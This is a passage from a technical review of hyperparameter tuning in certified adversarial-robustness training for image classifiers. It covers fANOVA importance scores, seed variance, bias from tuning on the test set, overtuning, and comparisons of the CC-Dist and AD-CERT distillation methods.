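The overall mean is 54 and the variance is 14. Averaged over both ramp-ups, low κ gives 51 and high κ gives 57. Each is 3 from the mean, for a variance of 9, so κ explains 9/14 of the total, or 64%. Averaged over both values of κ, the short ramp-up gives 52 and the long one gives 56. Each is 2 from the mean, so ramp-up explains 4/14, or 29%. The remaining 7% comes from the interaction between the two, because raising κ gains 4 points with a short ramp-up but 8 with a long one.

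Hutter and colleagues studied a real text-analysis algorithm with three settings and found that batch size explained 65% of the variation in the quality of its results. The interaction between batch size and the rate at which the algorithm discounted old information explained another 18%. This rate mattered much more when batches were small.

### What the importance scores leave out

A few failed training runs can distort the shares. If the network with high κ and a long ramp-up had failed, reaching only 10%, the interaction's share would rise from 7% to 40%, and κ's would fall to 27%. High κ would also look harmful on average, although it is still the better choice with a short ramp-up. *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2019) reports this problem in real tuning data, where a few very bad combinations made each setting look unimportant on its own.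 It addresses the problem by running fANOVA on only the best configurations.

Hutter and colleagues offer a similar remedy, which can change the answer substantially. For one optimisation program, individual settings explained 55% of the variation over the whole search space but only 5% of the improvements over the defaults. The settings with the largest effects were best left at their defaults. Kaulen and colleagues do not mention restricting their analysis this way, so their scores may partly reflect which settings can ruin a network.

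fANOVA also needs a large and representative sample, as *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) points out. Here, 90 of every 100 trials went to regions that already looked promising, so the forest has little data on the rest of the search space and none on values outside the search ranges. It also cannot reliably separate the effects of settings that changed together. If most trials with a long warm-up also had an enlarged training radius, the forest might attribute the effect of either one to the other.

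The scores also don't show whether to raise or lower a setting, so Kaulen and colleagues plot them alongside the values used for the networks on each front.

The main limitation is that each fANOVA score covers only one of the two accuracies. A setting that raises natural accuracy and lowers certified accuracy will score highly for both, even if it only moves networks along the same front. fANOVA is therefore better at finding what controls the trade-off than what improved it. A direct test would start from a published configuration, change one setting to its tuned value and retrain. Kaulen and colleagues report no such test, so the explanations below rest largely on comparing whole configurations.

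### Natural loss in IBP and CROWN-IBP

For IBP and CROWN-IBP, the two κ settings were highly important in every test. The table gives the final κ (the weight on the natural loss after ramp-up), calculated from the two published numbers.

| Test | Method | Highest natural | Middle | Highest certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
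| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Mao and colleagues used no natural loss for either method in any test. They had tried weights of up to 0.3 for it, but 17 of the 18 weights in the table are higher, so their grid left out nearly the whole range that worked well here.

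The strongest evidence for keeping the natural loss comes from CROWN-IBP at 2/255. The network with a final κ of 0.63 has 8.7 points more natural accuracy and 3.8 points more certified accuracy than CTBench's, although the two networks also differed in other ways, including the use of loss fusion. For IBP at the same radius, the network with a final κ of 0.18 only matched CTBench's certified accuracy but had 1.7 points more natural accuracy.

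A network can become certifiable with about 90% of the weight on the natural loss because the IBP loss is usually much larger. Even in the toy network from the first section, where the IBP loss is only about three times as large, it would make up 28% of the total at κ = 0.89.

Training on a larger radius than the test radius raises the IBP loss further, so it can offset a high κ. Kaulen and colleagues found that the training radius was influential for IBP at 8/255 and on Tiny ImageNet, and that larger values gave higher certified accuracy. Two of the listed networks at 8/255 fit this finding well. They have nearly the same final κ, but one was trained at the test radius and the other at 1.47 times that radius. The second has 2.5 points more certified accuracy and 5.9 points less natural accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, however, the listed IBP network with the largest training radius has the lowest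 certified accuracy, probably because it also has the highest κ.

Kaulen and colleagues also credit longer warm-up and ramp-up phases. The listed IBP networks clearly support this for ramp-up only at 8/255, where the ramp-up lasted 129 to 163 epochs, compared with 120 in CTBench. In the other two tests, only one of the six networks had a ramp-up longer than CTBench's 80 epochs.

Another influential setting in CROWN-IBP is the final β, which determines how much of the tighter CROWN-IBP bound remains after ramp-up. On CIFAR-10 the best value depends on the radius. In the listed networks it was between 0.87 and 1 at 2/255, but below 0.06 at 8/255, where training therefore ended on almost pure IBP bounds. This agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found for linear bounds. CTBench kept β at 1 throughout, which may explain why its CROWN-IBP network at 8/255 certified fewer images than the original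 one. On Tiny ImageNet, which has the smallest radius, the final β was between 0.63 and 0.75, so the best value doesn't simply rise as the radius shrinks.

### Box size, attack and radius in SABR and MTL-IBP

The trade-off parameters τ and α were very important in every test. The attack settings and the enlarged training radius also mattered in many of them. The table gives the range over the listed networks, with CTBench's choice in brackets. Radii are multiples of the normal value.

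| Test | Method | τ or α | Training radius | Attack radius | Warm-up epochs | Ramp-up epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 0.012–0.029 (0.1) | 1.14–1.55 (1.5) | 2.64–2.93 (1) | 1–3 (1) | 104–108 (80) |
| | MTL-IBP | 0.001–0.002 (0.01) | 1.08–1.17 (1) | 1.94–2.28 (2) | 4–5 (1) | 74–83 (80) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 0.305–0.5 (0.7) | 1–1.48 (1) | 1.35–2.74 (1) | 4–5 (1) | 102–147 (120) |
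| | MTL-IBP | 0.216–0.5 (0.5) | 1–1.10 (1) | 1 (1) | 0–4 (1) | 111–160 (120) |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 0.001–0.002 (0.4) | 1.27–1.78 (1) | 1.78–2.72 (1) | 1–2 (1) | 25–44 (80) |
| | MTL-IBP | 0.001 (0.05) | 1.29–1.30 (1) | 2.24–2.28 (1) | 5 (1) | 86–87 (80) |

The tuned settings differ most from CTBench's on Tiny ImageNet, where α is 50 times smaller and τ is at least 200 times smaller. The accuracy gains for SABR and MTL-IBP were also largest there. For MTL-IBP at 8/255, where the search brought little improvement, the tuned settings are close to CTBench's.

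SABR's τ at 2/255 differs less than it appears to, because CTBench also used ReLU shrinking, which multiplied the interval bounds by 0.8 at each of the network's six ReLU layers. Since 0.8⁶ is about 0.26, a box with τ = 0.1 ends up roughly as wide as an unshrunk box with τ = 0.026, which is within the tuned range. The search could enlarge the attack radius instead of using ReLU shrinking.

Kaulen and colleagues attribute MTL-IBP's better trade-offs at 2/255 to longer warm-up. The tuned networks use four or five warm-up epochs, compared with one in CTBench, while ramp-up and attack radius are almost unchanged. But α is also five to ten times smaller in the tuned networks, and CTBench gave the natural loss a weight of 0.1, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the warm-up contributed.

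Neither the ramp-up length nor the number of attack steps has a single best value. On Tiny ImageNet, SABR did better with a shorter ramp-up, but MTL-IBP's ramp-up was slightly longer there than CTBench's. Mao and colleagues found that using more than one attack step lowered MTL-IBP's certified accuracy in every test except CIFAR-10 at 2/255, so they used a single step in the other tests. But the MTL-IBP network with the highest certified accuracy on the tuned front at 8/255 used ten steps, and it certified more images than CTBench's network.

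Findings like these suggest that the settings interact, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that complex interactions govern the trade-off. They report fANOVA scores only for individual settings, although fANOVA can also measure interactions. Their best evidence for interactions comes from a separate experiment.

### Sweeping α alone

If α controls the trade-off, it might be enough to vary only α in one good configuration. Kaulen and colleagues tried this with MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, keeping every other setting at its published value and training with 20 values of α between 0.000001 and 1, each roughly twice the one before. They compared the front with the one from the full search, using CROWN to measure certified accuracy.

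At 8/255 the two fronts were about equally good. At 2/255 the full search also matched the sweep and in places beat it.

This is a good result for the sweep, which trained 20 networks against the full search's 300. The comparison also favoured the full search, which was maximising results from fast verifiers such as CROWN, whereas the published settings were meant for a complete verifier. However, the sweep started from settings that experts had tuned by hand, while the full search started from scratch, and the figure of 20 networks doesn't account for that tuning.

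The sweep may have done better at 8/255 than at 2/255 because it varies only α. At 8/255, the tuned MTL-IBP networks use the normal attack radius and almost the normal training radius, so fixing these settings has little effect on the results. At 2/255, the best networks combine a small α with a longer warm-up and a larger training radius, which a sweep of α cannot produce.

SABR gives a clearer example of what a sweep of τ with the other hyperparameters fixed would miss. Two networks on its front at 2/255 both have τ = 0.012, but one has 4.1 points more certified accuracy and only 1.1 points less natural accuracy. That network was trained with a larger radius, an L1 penalty more than three times as heavy, and a learning rate almost eight times lower.

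A one-parameter sweep is therefore reasonable when someone has already tuned the other settings well on the same data and radius, and when the best values of those settings change little along the front. MTL-IBP at 8/255 seems to meet both conditions. Tiny ImageNet probably does not, since the tuned settings there are far from the published ones, but nobody has reported a sweep on it. A new method has no expert configuration to start from, and sweeping from a poor one would produce a curve of undertuned networks. Such a curve could be more misleading than a single point because it looks like a front.

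### Advice for tuning

For someone training a CNN7 on similar data, the results support a few starting points:

- With IBP or CROWN-IBP, keep some natural loss to the end of training, and try final κ values well above 0.3.
- With CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10, keep β near 1 at 2/255 and lower it to about 0 at 8/255.
- With SABR or MTL-IBP at small radii, try values of τ or α far below the published ones, together with an enlarged attack radius.
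- Tune the training radius in every method, up to at least 1.5 times the test radius.
- On Tiny ImageNet, try a weaker version of Shi and colleagues' regulariser with CROWN-IBP. Two of the three listed networks have weights below 0.1, compared with 0.2 in CTBench.
- Try optimisers other than Adam. Only 7 of the 35 listed networks use it, while 19 use RAdam, although networks on the same front often have similar settings and are not independent evidence.

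Copying a whole configuration is safer than combining values from several, especially when choosing a learning rate. The tuned MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 used learning rates of 0.003 to 0.006, compared with 0.0005 in CTBench, but they also trained on 512 images per step instead of 128. The best learning rate usually increases with batch size, so these rates may be too high for smaller batches.

Tuning only the most important settings would be a compromise between a sweep and a full search. Hutter and colleagues tried this by tuning three of a small neural network's eight settings and 10 of an optimisation program's 76. The smaller searches gave good results and were often faster than the full ones, but a full search was first needed to identify which settings to tune. Full searches have now been run for four certified training methods. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, a reduced search might cover α,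 the training and attack radii, and the warm-up length, with the rest fixed at values from the published front.

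## Random seeds, test-set tuning and the reliability of the fronts

Training the same configuration twice produces two different networks. The random seed determines the initial weights, the order of the training images and the starting points of the attacks, and graphics processors add small differences even when the seed stays the same. Kaulen and colleagues trained each configuration only once during the search, so a configuration could be on the front by luck, or a better one could miss it. They also selected configurations by their accuracy on the test images, which favours configurations that happen to suit those images.

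### How a front collects lucky runs

Suppose ten configurations are equally good, and the certified accuracy of a single run follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. On average, the best of the ten runs will score 1.54 standard deviations above the common mean:

1.54 × 0.3 ≈ 0.46 points.

With 100 equally good configurations, the best score exceeds the mean by 2.51 standard deviations on average, or 0.75 points. Retraining the winner with a new seed would, on average, bring its score back to the mean. The bias is smaller when one configuration is truly much better than the others, because it doesn't need luck to win.

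Chance can also create what looks like a trade-off. Imagine training a single configuration ten times, with natural and certified accuracy varying independently of each other. Sort the runs from the highest natural accuracy to the lowest. The k-th run is on the front only if its certified accuracy is the highest of the first k, which has a probability of 1/k. The expected number of runs on the front is therefore

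1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.9.

About three of the ten runs would form a front, although all ten used identical settings.

Kaulen and colleagues merged the fronts from three seeds, but this doesn't remove the bias, because keeping the best results of three searches creates more chances for a lucky result to be included. Only training the same configuration several times and averaging the results would remove it.

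After the search, Kaulen and colleagues trained each configuration on the CIFAR-10 fronts at 2/255 with three seeds. Some configurations dominated others when the accuracies were averaged over the seeds, so the points no longer formed a front. Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that the search may have overfitted to its training seed, but say that repeating every trial during the search would take too much compute.

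### Seed variation in CTBench

Mao and colleagues used one fixed seed for the main results of CTBench, then repeated the training with three seeds. IBP at 2/255 had the largest standard deviations, 0.72 points for natural accuracy and 0.68 for certified accuracy. SABR's were 0.28 and 0.22 in the same setting. On MNIST at 0.3, the standard deviation of certified accuracy was at most 0.21 points for every method.

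At 8/255, such variation is enough to rearrange the ranking by certified accuracy.

| Method | Fixed seed | Mean of three seeds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 35.41% | 35.23% | 0.18 |
| SABR | 35.34% | 34.97% | 0.62 |
| IBP | 35.28% | 34.99% | 0.28 |
| TAPS | 35.25% | 34.89% | 0.40 |
| STAPS | 35.11% | 35.32% | 0.25 |
| CROWN-IBP | 32.59% | 32.49% | 0.18 |

STAPS moves from fifth place to first. The only safe conclusion from the table is that CROWN-IBP, with CTBench's settings, did worse than the other five methods.

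CTBench's figures also show slight selection bias. Across all five tests and six methods, the certified accuracy in the main table is higher than the three-seed mean in 23 of 30 cases. We would expect about 15 if the fixed seed favoured neither higher nor lower results. On CIFAR-10 the average excess is 0.23 points. The bias probably arose because Mao and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best certified accuracy with that seed. Natural accuracy, which they did not try to maximise, is above its mean in only 18 cases.

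Earlier papers usually reported the best of three seeds, so their results are also biased upward. The best of three runs that differ only in their seed is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, where CTBench measured a standard deviation of 0.37 in certified accuracy, that would be about 0.3 points. Because selection favors lucky runs in both the tuned front and the published results, part of the bias cancels when they are compared.

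Mao and colleagues write that their improvements over the literature exceed three standard deviations in most cases. For certified accuracy, their three-seed means beat the literature by that margin in 15 of the 30 comparisons, but in none of the six at 8/255.

### What a half-point threshold can support

Kaulen and colleagues set their half-point threshold for significant differences at the largest standard deviation they observed when training each method with three seeds.

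One standard deviation is a lenient threshold for comparing two single runs, because both runs vary. If each has a standard deviation s, their difference has a standard deviation of √2 · s. Two runs of the same configuration would then differ by more than 0.5 points about 48% of the time if s = 0.5, and 24% of the time if s = 0.3. At the usual 5% error rate, the difference would have to exceed about 1.4 points for s = 0.5 and 0.8 points for s = 0.3. Three runs give only a rough estimate of s, and the true value could plausibly be half as large as the estimate or several times larger.

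The evidence for undertuning easily holds under a stricter threshold. In all 19 comparisons outside MNIST where a tuned network dominates a published one, the tuned network's natural accuracy is at least one point higher. Natural and certified accuracy are both more than 0.5 points higher in 13 of these comparisons, and more than 1.4 points higher in 11.

The order of the methods by highest certified accuracy at 8/255 is mostly unknown because the gaps are so small. MTL-IBP leads IBP by 0.39 points, and IBP leads SABR by the same amount, which is below even the lenient threshold of 0.5 points. MTL-IBP's lead over SABR is 0.78 points, which is above that threshold but below the stricter one of 0.8. At the other end of the fronts, IBP's best natural accuracy is three points above that of SABR and MTL-IBP, too large a gap for seeds to explain.

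On MNIST, the tuned IBP network with 94.00% certified accuracy leads the listed MTL-IBP network by 0.27 points and the better of the two listed SABR networks by 0.45. Both leads are below the 0.5-point threshold, but that threshold was derived from CIFAR-10 and may be too strict for MNIST, where results vary less. Based on CTBench's standard deviations, the lead over MTL-IBP is about 1.2 standard deviations of the difference and could easily be due to chance, while the lead over SABR is nearly four. CROWN-IBP's shortfall of 0.65 points against CTBench is also too large to be due to chance, which supports attributing it to the search.

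### Why ordinary training varies far more

Le and Cao (2026) found much larger seed effects in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds, stopped each at 99.4% natural accuracy, and ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images with a limit of five minutes per image. At ε = 0.007, the average certified share was 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, compared with 0.057 points for natural accuracy. For networks that classified images of the Martian surface by whether they contained frost, the standard deviation of the certified share reached 11.8 points.

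Le and Cao compare these values with the gains claimed in 11 papers, none of which reported confidence intervals. The 11 include the original CROWN-IBP and SABR papers, whose largest claimed gains were 9.85 and 7.26 points. Le and Cao conclude that such results are probably unconvincing.

This conclusion does not carry over to certified training, because Le and Cao trained their networks with the ordinary loss. That loss does not reward networks for being easy to verify, so whether a proof succeeds at a given radius depends largely on chance. Certified training optimises directly for provability. In CTBench, the standard deviation on MNIST is at most 0.21 points at ε = 0.3, a radius more than 40 times as large as theirs. SABR's advantage over IBP at 2/255 is more than ten times the standard deviation of either method's certified accuracy. Le and Cao's call for confidence intervals still applies,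 because many claimed advances are much smaller than SABR's.

They also tested whether the networks that were easier to certify on some images were also easier to certify on others. They split the 100 images into two halves and correlated the ten networks' certified shares on one half with their shares on the other. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.97 at every radius, so some networks really were easier to certify than others. On the Mars images it fell as low as 0.31. But with only 50 images in each half, chance alone can weaken a correlation considerably, especially when the networks differ less from one another.

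The MNIST result affects how a front should be used. A comparison of training methods should average results over several seeds, so that it doesn't reward a lucky one. But someone who deploys a saved network keeps the benefit of its lucky seed, provided that the seed led to better weights and the network didn't just happen to do well on the chosen test images.

### Tuning on the test images

Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test set to make their results comparable with earlier work, which commonly did the same, though they call the practice clearly problematic. They defend their seed variation by noting that training never used the test images. This is only a partial defence, because the search used those images to decide which configurations to keep.

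Sampling theory gives some idea of how much this can distort the results. A network with a true certified accuracy of 64% will typically score within about 0.5 points of that on 10,000 random images. Selecting among many networks makes larger errors more likely. For K networks fixed in advance and n test images, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with probability 1 − δ that no measured accuracy is further from its true value than

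√( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) ).

With K = 300, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 2.17 points. Measuring two accuracies per network doubles the number of estimates that must fall within the limit, but the limit grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number, so it rises to just 2.25 points. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) proves more generally that guarantees that hold for each objective separately also hold for all of them together, at a minor loss of confidence.

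The formula is only a guide, because Bayesian optimisation uses earlier test results to choose later configurations. It also gives a worst case, because networks tend to fail on the same images. An unusually easy test set therefore raises all their scores and affects the differences between them much less.

To measure the effect, Kaulen and colleagues set aside a random 20% of CIFAR-10's training images as a validation set and repeated the whole search, choosing configurations by their accuracy on those images. They evaluated the resulting networks on the test set using α,β-CROWN with the full 1,000-second limit. At 2/255, the fronts tuned on the test set strictly dominated the validation-tuned ones for all four methods, and at 8/255 they did so almost everywhere. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well certified training generalises.

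The experiment may not support such a strong conclusion, because the two searches also differed in the amount of training data. The validation search trained on 40,000 images instead of 50,000, so with 512 images per step, each epoch had about 78 weight updates instead of 98. The paper does not say whether Kaulen and colleagues retrained the chosen configurations on all 50,000 images before the final test. If they did not, part of the drop comes from less data and fewer updates rather than from bias due to tuning on the test set. CTRAIN's package description on PyPI lists the study's scripts and result files, so the code may show whether they retrained.

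Retraining the configurations from both searches on the same 50,000 images with new seeds would give a cleaner comparison. Any remaining difference on the test set would then come from which configurations each search selected.

### Whether the order of the methods survives

The published comparison compares each method's validation-tuned front with its own test-tuned front, but does not discuss how the methods rank after validation tuning. All four methods had the same advantage of test-set tuning in the main study, so much of the bias should cancel between them, but not necessarily all of it. Selecting the best result inflates accuracy more for a method whose results vary more. With CTBench's standard deviations at 2/255, the best of ten runs with the same expected accuracy would overstate certified accuracy by about 1.0 points for IBP but only 0.3 for SABR. This would make SABR's lead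 over IBP look smaller than it is.

That lead of SABR over IBP is at least 8.5 points on both accuracies. Even if the test set had raised SABR's results by 2.25 points and lowered IBP's by the same amount, this would explain only 4.5 points of the lead. SABR and MTL-IBP have similarly large leads over both older methods on Tiny ImageNet. SABR's lead of about 3.5 points over CROWN-IBP at 2/255 is also much larger than the seed variation, and would probably remain. By contrast, MTL-IBP's best certified accuracy on that test is only 0.12 points higher than SABR's, and this difference could disappear or reverse with new seeds, different test images or validation tuning.

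### Overtuning

In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) measured how often hyperparameter search leads to overtuning, which means replacing a configuration with one that looks better on the validation data but is worse on the test data. They distinguish overtuning from meta-overfitting, the gap between a configuration's test error and its validation error.

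Suppose a search finds three configurations in turn, each the best so far on validation data:

| Configuration | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20.0% | 21.0% |
| Second | 19.5% | 20.2% |
| Third | 19.2% | 20.6% |

Meta-overfitting at the end is 20.6 − 19.2 = 1.4 points. This makes the validation result too optimistic, but does no harm if the configurations are still ranked correctly. Overtuning is 20.6 − 20.2 = 0.4 points, because the search replaced the second configuration with the third. Relative overtuning divides this loss by the largest improvement in test error during the search, 21.0 − 20.2 = 0.8 points. The result is 0.5, which means the search lost half of what it had gained. A value above 1 means that the final configuration is worse than the first one tried.

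Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs. Among runs where tuning had measurably helped, about 60% had no overtuning, and about 10% had a relative overtuning above 1. More data reduced overtuning, as did testing each configuration on several splits. Longer searches made it more likely, though the effect levelled off. Bayesian optimisation overtuned slightly more often than random search, but less severely.

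Most of these runs used tabular data rather than images, and the worst cases came from small data sets. In the collection Schneider and colleagues examined most closely, the data sets had between 500 and 5,000 examples. A validation set of 10,000 images should make severe overtuning less likely in certified training. But the search by Kaulen and colleagues used a single split and maximised accuracy, and Schneider and colleagues found more overtuning with each of these choices than with the alternatives. Nobody can measure overtuning in the main study, because it used the same images for validation and testing, which makes the two scores identical.

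One remedy, which Schneider and colleagues expect to help but did not test, is to keep the configurations for which the surrogate predicts the best results, rather than those with the best observed results. This would take almost no extra work here. The surrogate's predictions also draw on neighbouring configurations, so a single lucky run has less influence.

### Fronts on new data

With two objectives, moving to new data can also change which configurations belong on the front. Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, propose a way of measuring this. Consider three networks that form a front on validation images:

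| Network | Validation, natural / certified | Test, natural / certified |
|---|---|---|
| D | 80.0% / 60.0% | 79.5% / 60.5% |
| E | 79.0% / 62.0% | 79.0% / 59.8% |
| F | 78.0% / 63.0% | 78.0% / 62.0% |

On the test images, D dominates E. Dropping E for this reason and reporting the front formed by D and F would make the search look better than it was, because a user who had to choose from the validation results might have picked E. It would also favor searches that return as many networks as possible, since the best ones could then be selected using the test set.

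Feurer and colleagues therefore compute two fronts from the test results. The optimistic front leaves out every network that another network dominates, so here it contains D and F. The pessimistic front leaves out every network that dominates another, so it contains E and F. The difference between their hypervolumes, called the approximation gap, measures how much the user's result depends on luck in choosing a network. By this standard, one method is better than another if its pessimistic hypervolume exceeds the other's optimistic hypervolume.

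They tried this on a small data set of loan applicants, tuning a random forest and a linear model for precision and recall.

| Trials | Random forest, validation | Random forest, test (pessimistic to optimistic) | Linear model, validation | Linear model, test (pessimistic to optimistic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.565 to 0.583 | 0.580 | 0.597 to 0.599 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.606 to 0.627 | 0.633 | 0.586 to 0.599 |
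| 500 | 0.656 | 0.572 to 0.638 | 0.634 | 0.564 to 0.592 |

The linear model is better after 50 trials, and the random forest is better after 200, although it does not dominate every linear model on the front. After 500 trials the ranges overlap, so the comparison is undecided, even though the random forest's validation hypervolume has kept rising.

The gaps should be smaller with 10,000 validation images, but the same reversal can happen in certified training. This happened in the three-seed retraining, where some configurations on the front turned out to dominate others. If Kaulen and colleagues followed their usual procedure in the validation experiment and dropped dominated networks after verifying them on the test set, their validation-tuned fronts are optimistic, and a user choosing from validation results could do worse than those fronts suggest.

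### A sounder protocol and its cost

A protocol that avoids these biases would have five steps:

1. Search on a validation set taken from the training images, as the example for CTRAIN's current search command already does.
2. Choose the front from the validation results, preferably with the surrogate's predictions.
3. Retrain every chosen configuration on all the training images, with several seeds that the search did not use.
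4. Verify the retrained networks on the test images, and report the mean and standard deviation of both accuracies.
5. Report the pessimistic front alongside the optimistic one.

The number of seeds needed depends on how small a difference one wants to detect. With k seeds per configuration, the difference between two averages has a standard error of s · √(2/k), where s is the standard deviation across seeds. A gap of 0.5 points is at least two standard errors wide with three seeds if s = 0.3, but only with eight if s = 0.5. IBP at 2/255, with a standard deviation near 0.7, would need 16.

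At the average training times in the study, retraining all 110 networks from the main fronts with three new seeds would take about 500 hours on one H100 graphics processor, compared with 7,500 hours for the original search. Training every configuration three times during the search would add about 15,000 hours. A compromise would be to repeat only the trials close to the front and measure them with the incomplete verifiers. This would also retest configurations that missed the front because of an unlucky seed.

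Complete verification takes the most computing time. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, verifying three sets of networks would take about 21,600 hours, compared with 7,200 for one set. But the limit could be much shorter. For the SABR and MTL-IBP fronts at 2/255, verifying one set took about 2,900 hours with the 1,000-second limit. Verifying three sets with a 100-second limit would take about 1,300 hours. Certified accuracies would be slightly lower, but each would come with an estimate of how much it varies.

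## How newer distillation methods compare with the tuned fronts

Two papers from 2026 claim new records for certified training with distillation, in which a certifiable network, the student, learns partly by imitating a second network, the teacher. The teacher is trained adversarially, which makes it more accurate and harder to attack than certifiable networks, although verifiers can prove almost nothing about it. Both papers support their claims mainly by comparing single configurations, so the claims are worth checking against the tuned fronts.

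### CC-Dist: imitating the teacher's features

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, added distillation to CC-IBP, the loss that averages the margins from an attack and from IBP. In the new method, CC-Dist, the student imitates the teacher's features, which are the values that enter the last layer. Ideally, the student's features would stay close to the teacher's everywhere in the ball. Let h(x′) be the student's features at x′ and t the teacher's features on the unperturbed image. The quantity to reduce is then

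maximum over x′ in B(x, ε) of ‖h(x′) − t‖²,

where ‖·‖² adds up the squared differences over all features. This maximum is as hard to compute as the worst-case loss, so CC-Dist approximates it in three steps:

1. PGD finds an image x_adv in the ball with a high classification loss. The distance between h(x_adv) and t gives a lower bound.
2. IBP gives an interval for each student feature. Taking the end further from the teacher's value, then adding up the squared distances, gives an upper bound.
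3. The coefficient α shrinks each interval towards the attacked feature, so its ends become (1 − α) · h(x_adv) + α · (IBP end). The further ends of these shrunken intervals give the distillation loss R(α).

In the toy network from the first section, suppose the teacher's two features are 1.2 and 0.4. The attack returns x = −1, where both student features are 0, so the lower bound is 1.44 + 0.16 = 1.60. The IBP intervals are both [0, 2], so the upper bound is 1.44 + 2.56 = 4.00. With α = 0.5, the intervals shrink to [0, 1] and R is 1.44 + 0.36 = 1.80. The true maximum is 3.20, at x = 1. The attack misses it because it is designed to find a high classification loss, not a large distance from the teacher.

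The full loss is

L_CC-IBP(α) + β · R(α).

Both terms use the same α because CC-IBP's averaged margin follows from the shrunken intervals. In the example, this margin is 0 − 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 = 0, halfway between the attack's 0.5 and IBP's −0.5. De Palma set β to 5 divided by the number of features in all the main experiments.

The table gives averages over six training runs. The last test uses ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, in 1,000 classes.

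| Test | Natural, CC-IBP | Natural, CC-Dist | Certified, CC-IBP | Certified, CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% | 81.59% | 63.51% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% | 55.18% | 34.89% | 35.05% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% | 43.86% | 26.45% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet 64 × 64, 1/255 | 26.41% | 28.62% | 13.56% | 14.12% |

The 95% confidence intervals overlap only for certified accuracy at 8/255. The CC-IBP networks came from the same code with β = 0, so the comparison is good evidence that distillation helps at these settings. Distillation also raised the natural accuracy of SABR and MTL-IBP by 1.8 to 2.8 points and their certified accuracy by 0.8 to 0.9 points at the two smaller radii tested, but gave neither method a clear gain at 8/255.

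The teacher has to be robust. At 2/255, when De Palma used an ordinarily trained teacher, the student's natural accuracy hardly changed, but its certified accuracy fell to 62.52%, below that of CC-IBP without a teacher.

CC-Dist got slightly more tuning than its baseline. On CIFAR-10, both used the α and L1 weight from De Palma and colleagues' earlier work on expressive losses, but for CC-Dist, De Palma also trained several teachers and chose among them by how well their students did. As in most of the field, all tuning used the evaluation images.

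The choice of α on Tiny ImageNet shows how single-point comparisons influence which results researchers report. With α = 0.003, CC-Dist reached 44.08% natural and 27.40% certified accuracy. De Palma instead chose α = 0.005, which gave 43.78% and 27.88%, beating every published result on both accuracies. The highest published certified accuracy was 27.73%, from CTBench's MTL-IBP network. But 27.88% comes from the first of six runs, and the average over all six is 27.61%, slightly below CTBench's result.

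De Palma also plotted the accuracies against β. At 2/255, natural accuracy rose steadily with β, while certified accuracy rose to a peak and then fell. So β is a second trade-off parameter, although the main results use only one value.

### AD-CERT: imitating the teacher's answers

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use the teacher's output probabilities instead of its features. Their loss, AD-CERT, is

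(1 − α) · KL( teacher on x ‖ student on x_adv ) + α · L_IBP.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two networks give every class the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. AD-CERT's formula is the same as MTL-IBP's except for the attack term, which compares the student's output on the attacked image with the teacher's output on the unperturbed image instead of with the correct label.

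The loss on a correct label keeps falling as the student's margin grows, whereas AD-CERT's attack term is smallest when the student's margin matches the teacher's. If the teacher gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, that margin is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The attack term is no longer a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT is not an expressive loss in De Palma and colleagues' sense. Unlike CC-Dist, AD-CERT also does not use the teacher in the IBP calculation.

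The student has to be trained on attacked images. Without the IBP term, a student trained to match the teacher only on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images withstood AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, on 30.72% of test images at 2/255. A student trained to match the teacher on attacked images withstood AutoAttack on 73.62%, slightly more than the teacher's 72.41%.

Melis and colleagues built AD-CERT in CTBench and tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They started from CTBench's settings for MTL-IBP and adjusted α by hand, guided by measures that included certified accuracy. Their baselines were mostly CTBench's results, plus De Palma's first-run results for CC-Dist. They report the highest certified accuracy of any ReLU network on all five tests, with an average lead of 0.37 points on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

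They also varied α from 0.05 down to 0.0005 on Tiny ImageNet. As α fell, natural accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply. Another plot compares AD-CERT with several earlier methods as their coefficients vary, and AD-CERT reaches the highest certified accuracy. This plot is closer to a comparison of fronts, but it has the usual weakness of a one-parameter sweep.

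### Features or answers

The two papers report conflicting results on what the student should imitate. At 2/255, De Palma tried distilling outputs and got 80.61% natural and 63.65% certified accuracy, both lower than CC-Dist's 81.55% and 64.60%. Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist in CTBench with AD-CERT's settings and found that imitating outputs gave up to 5.40 points more certified accuracy.

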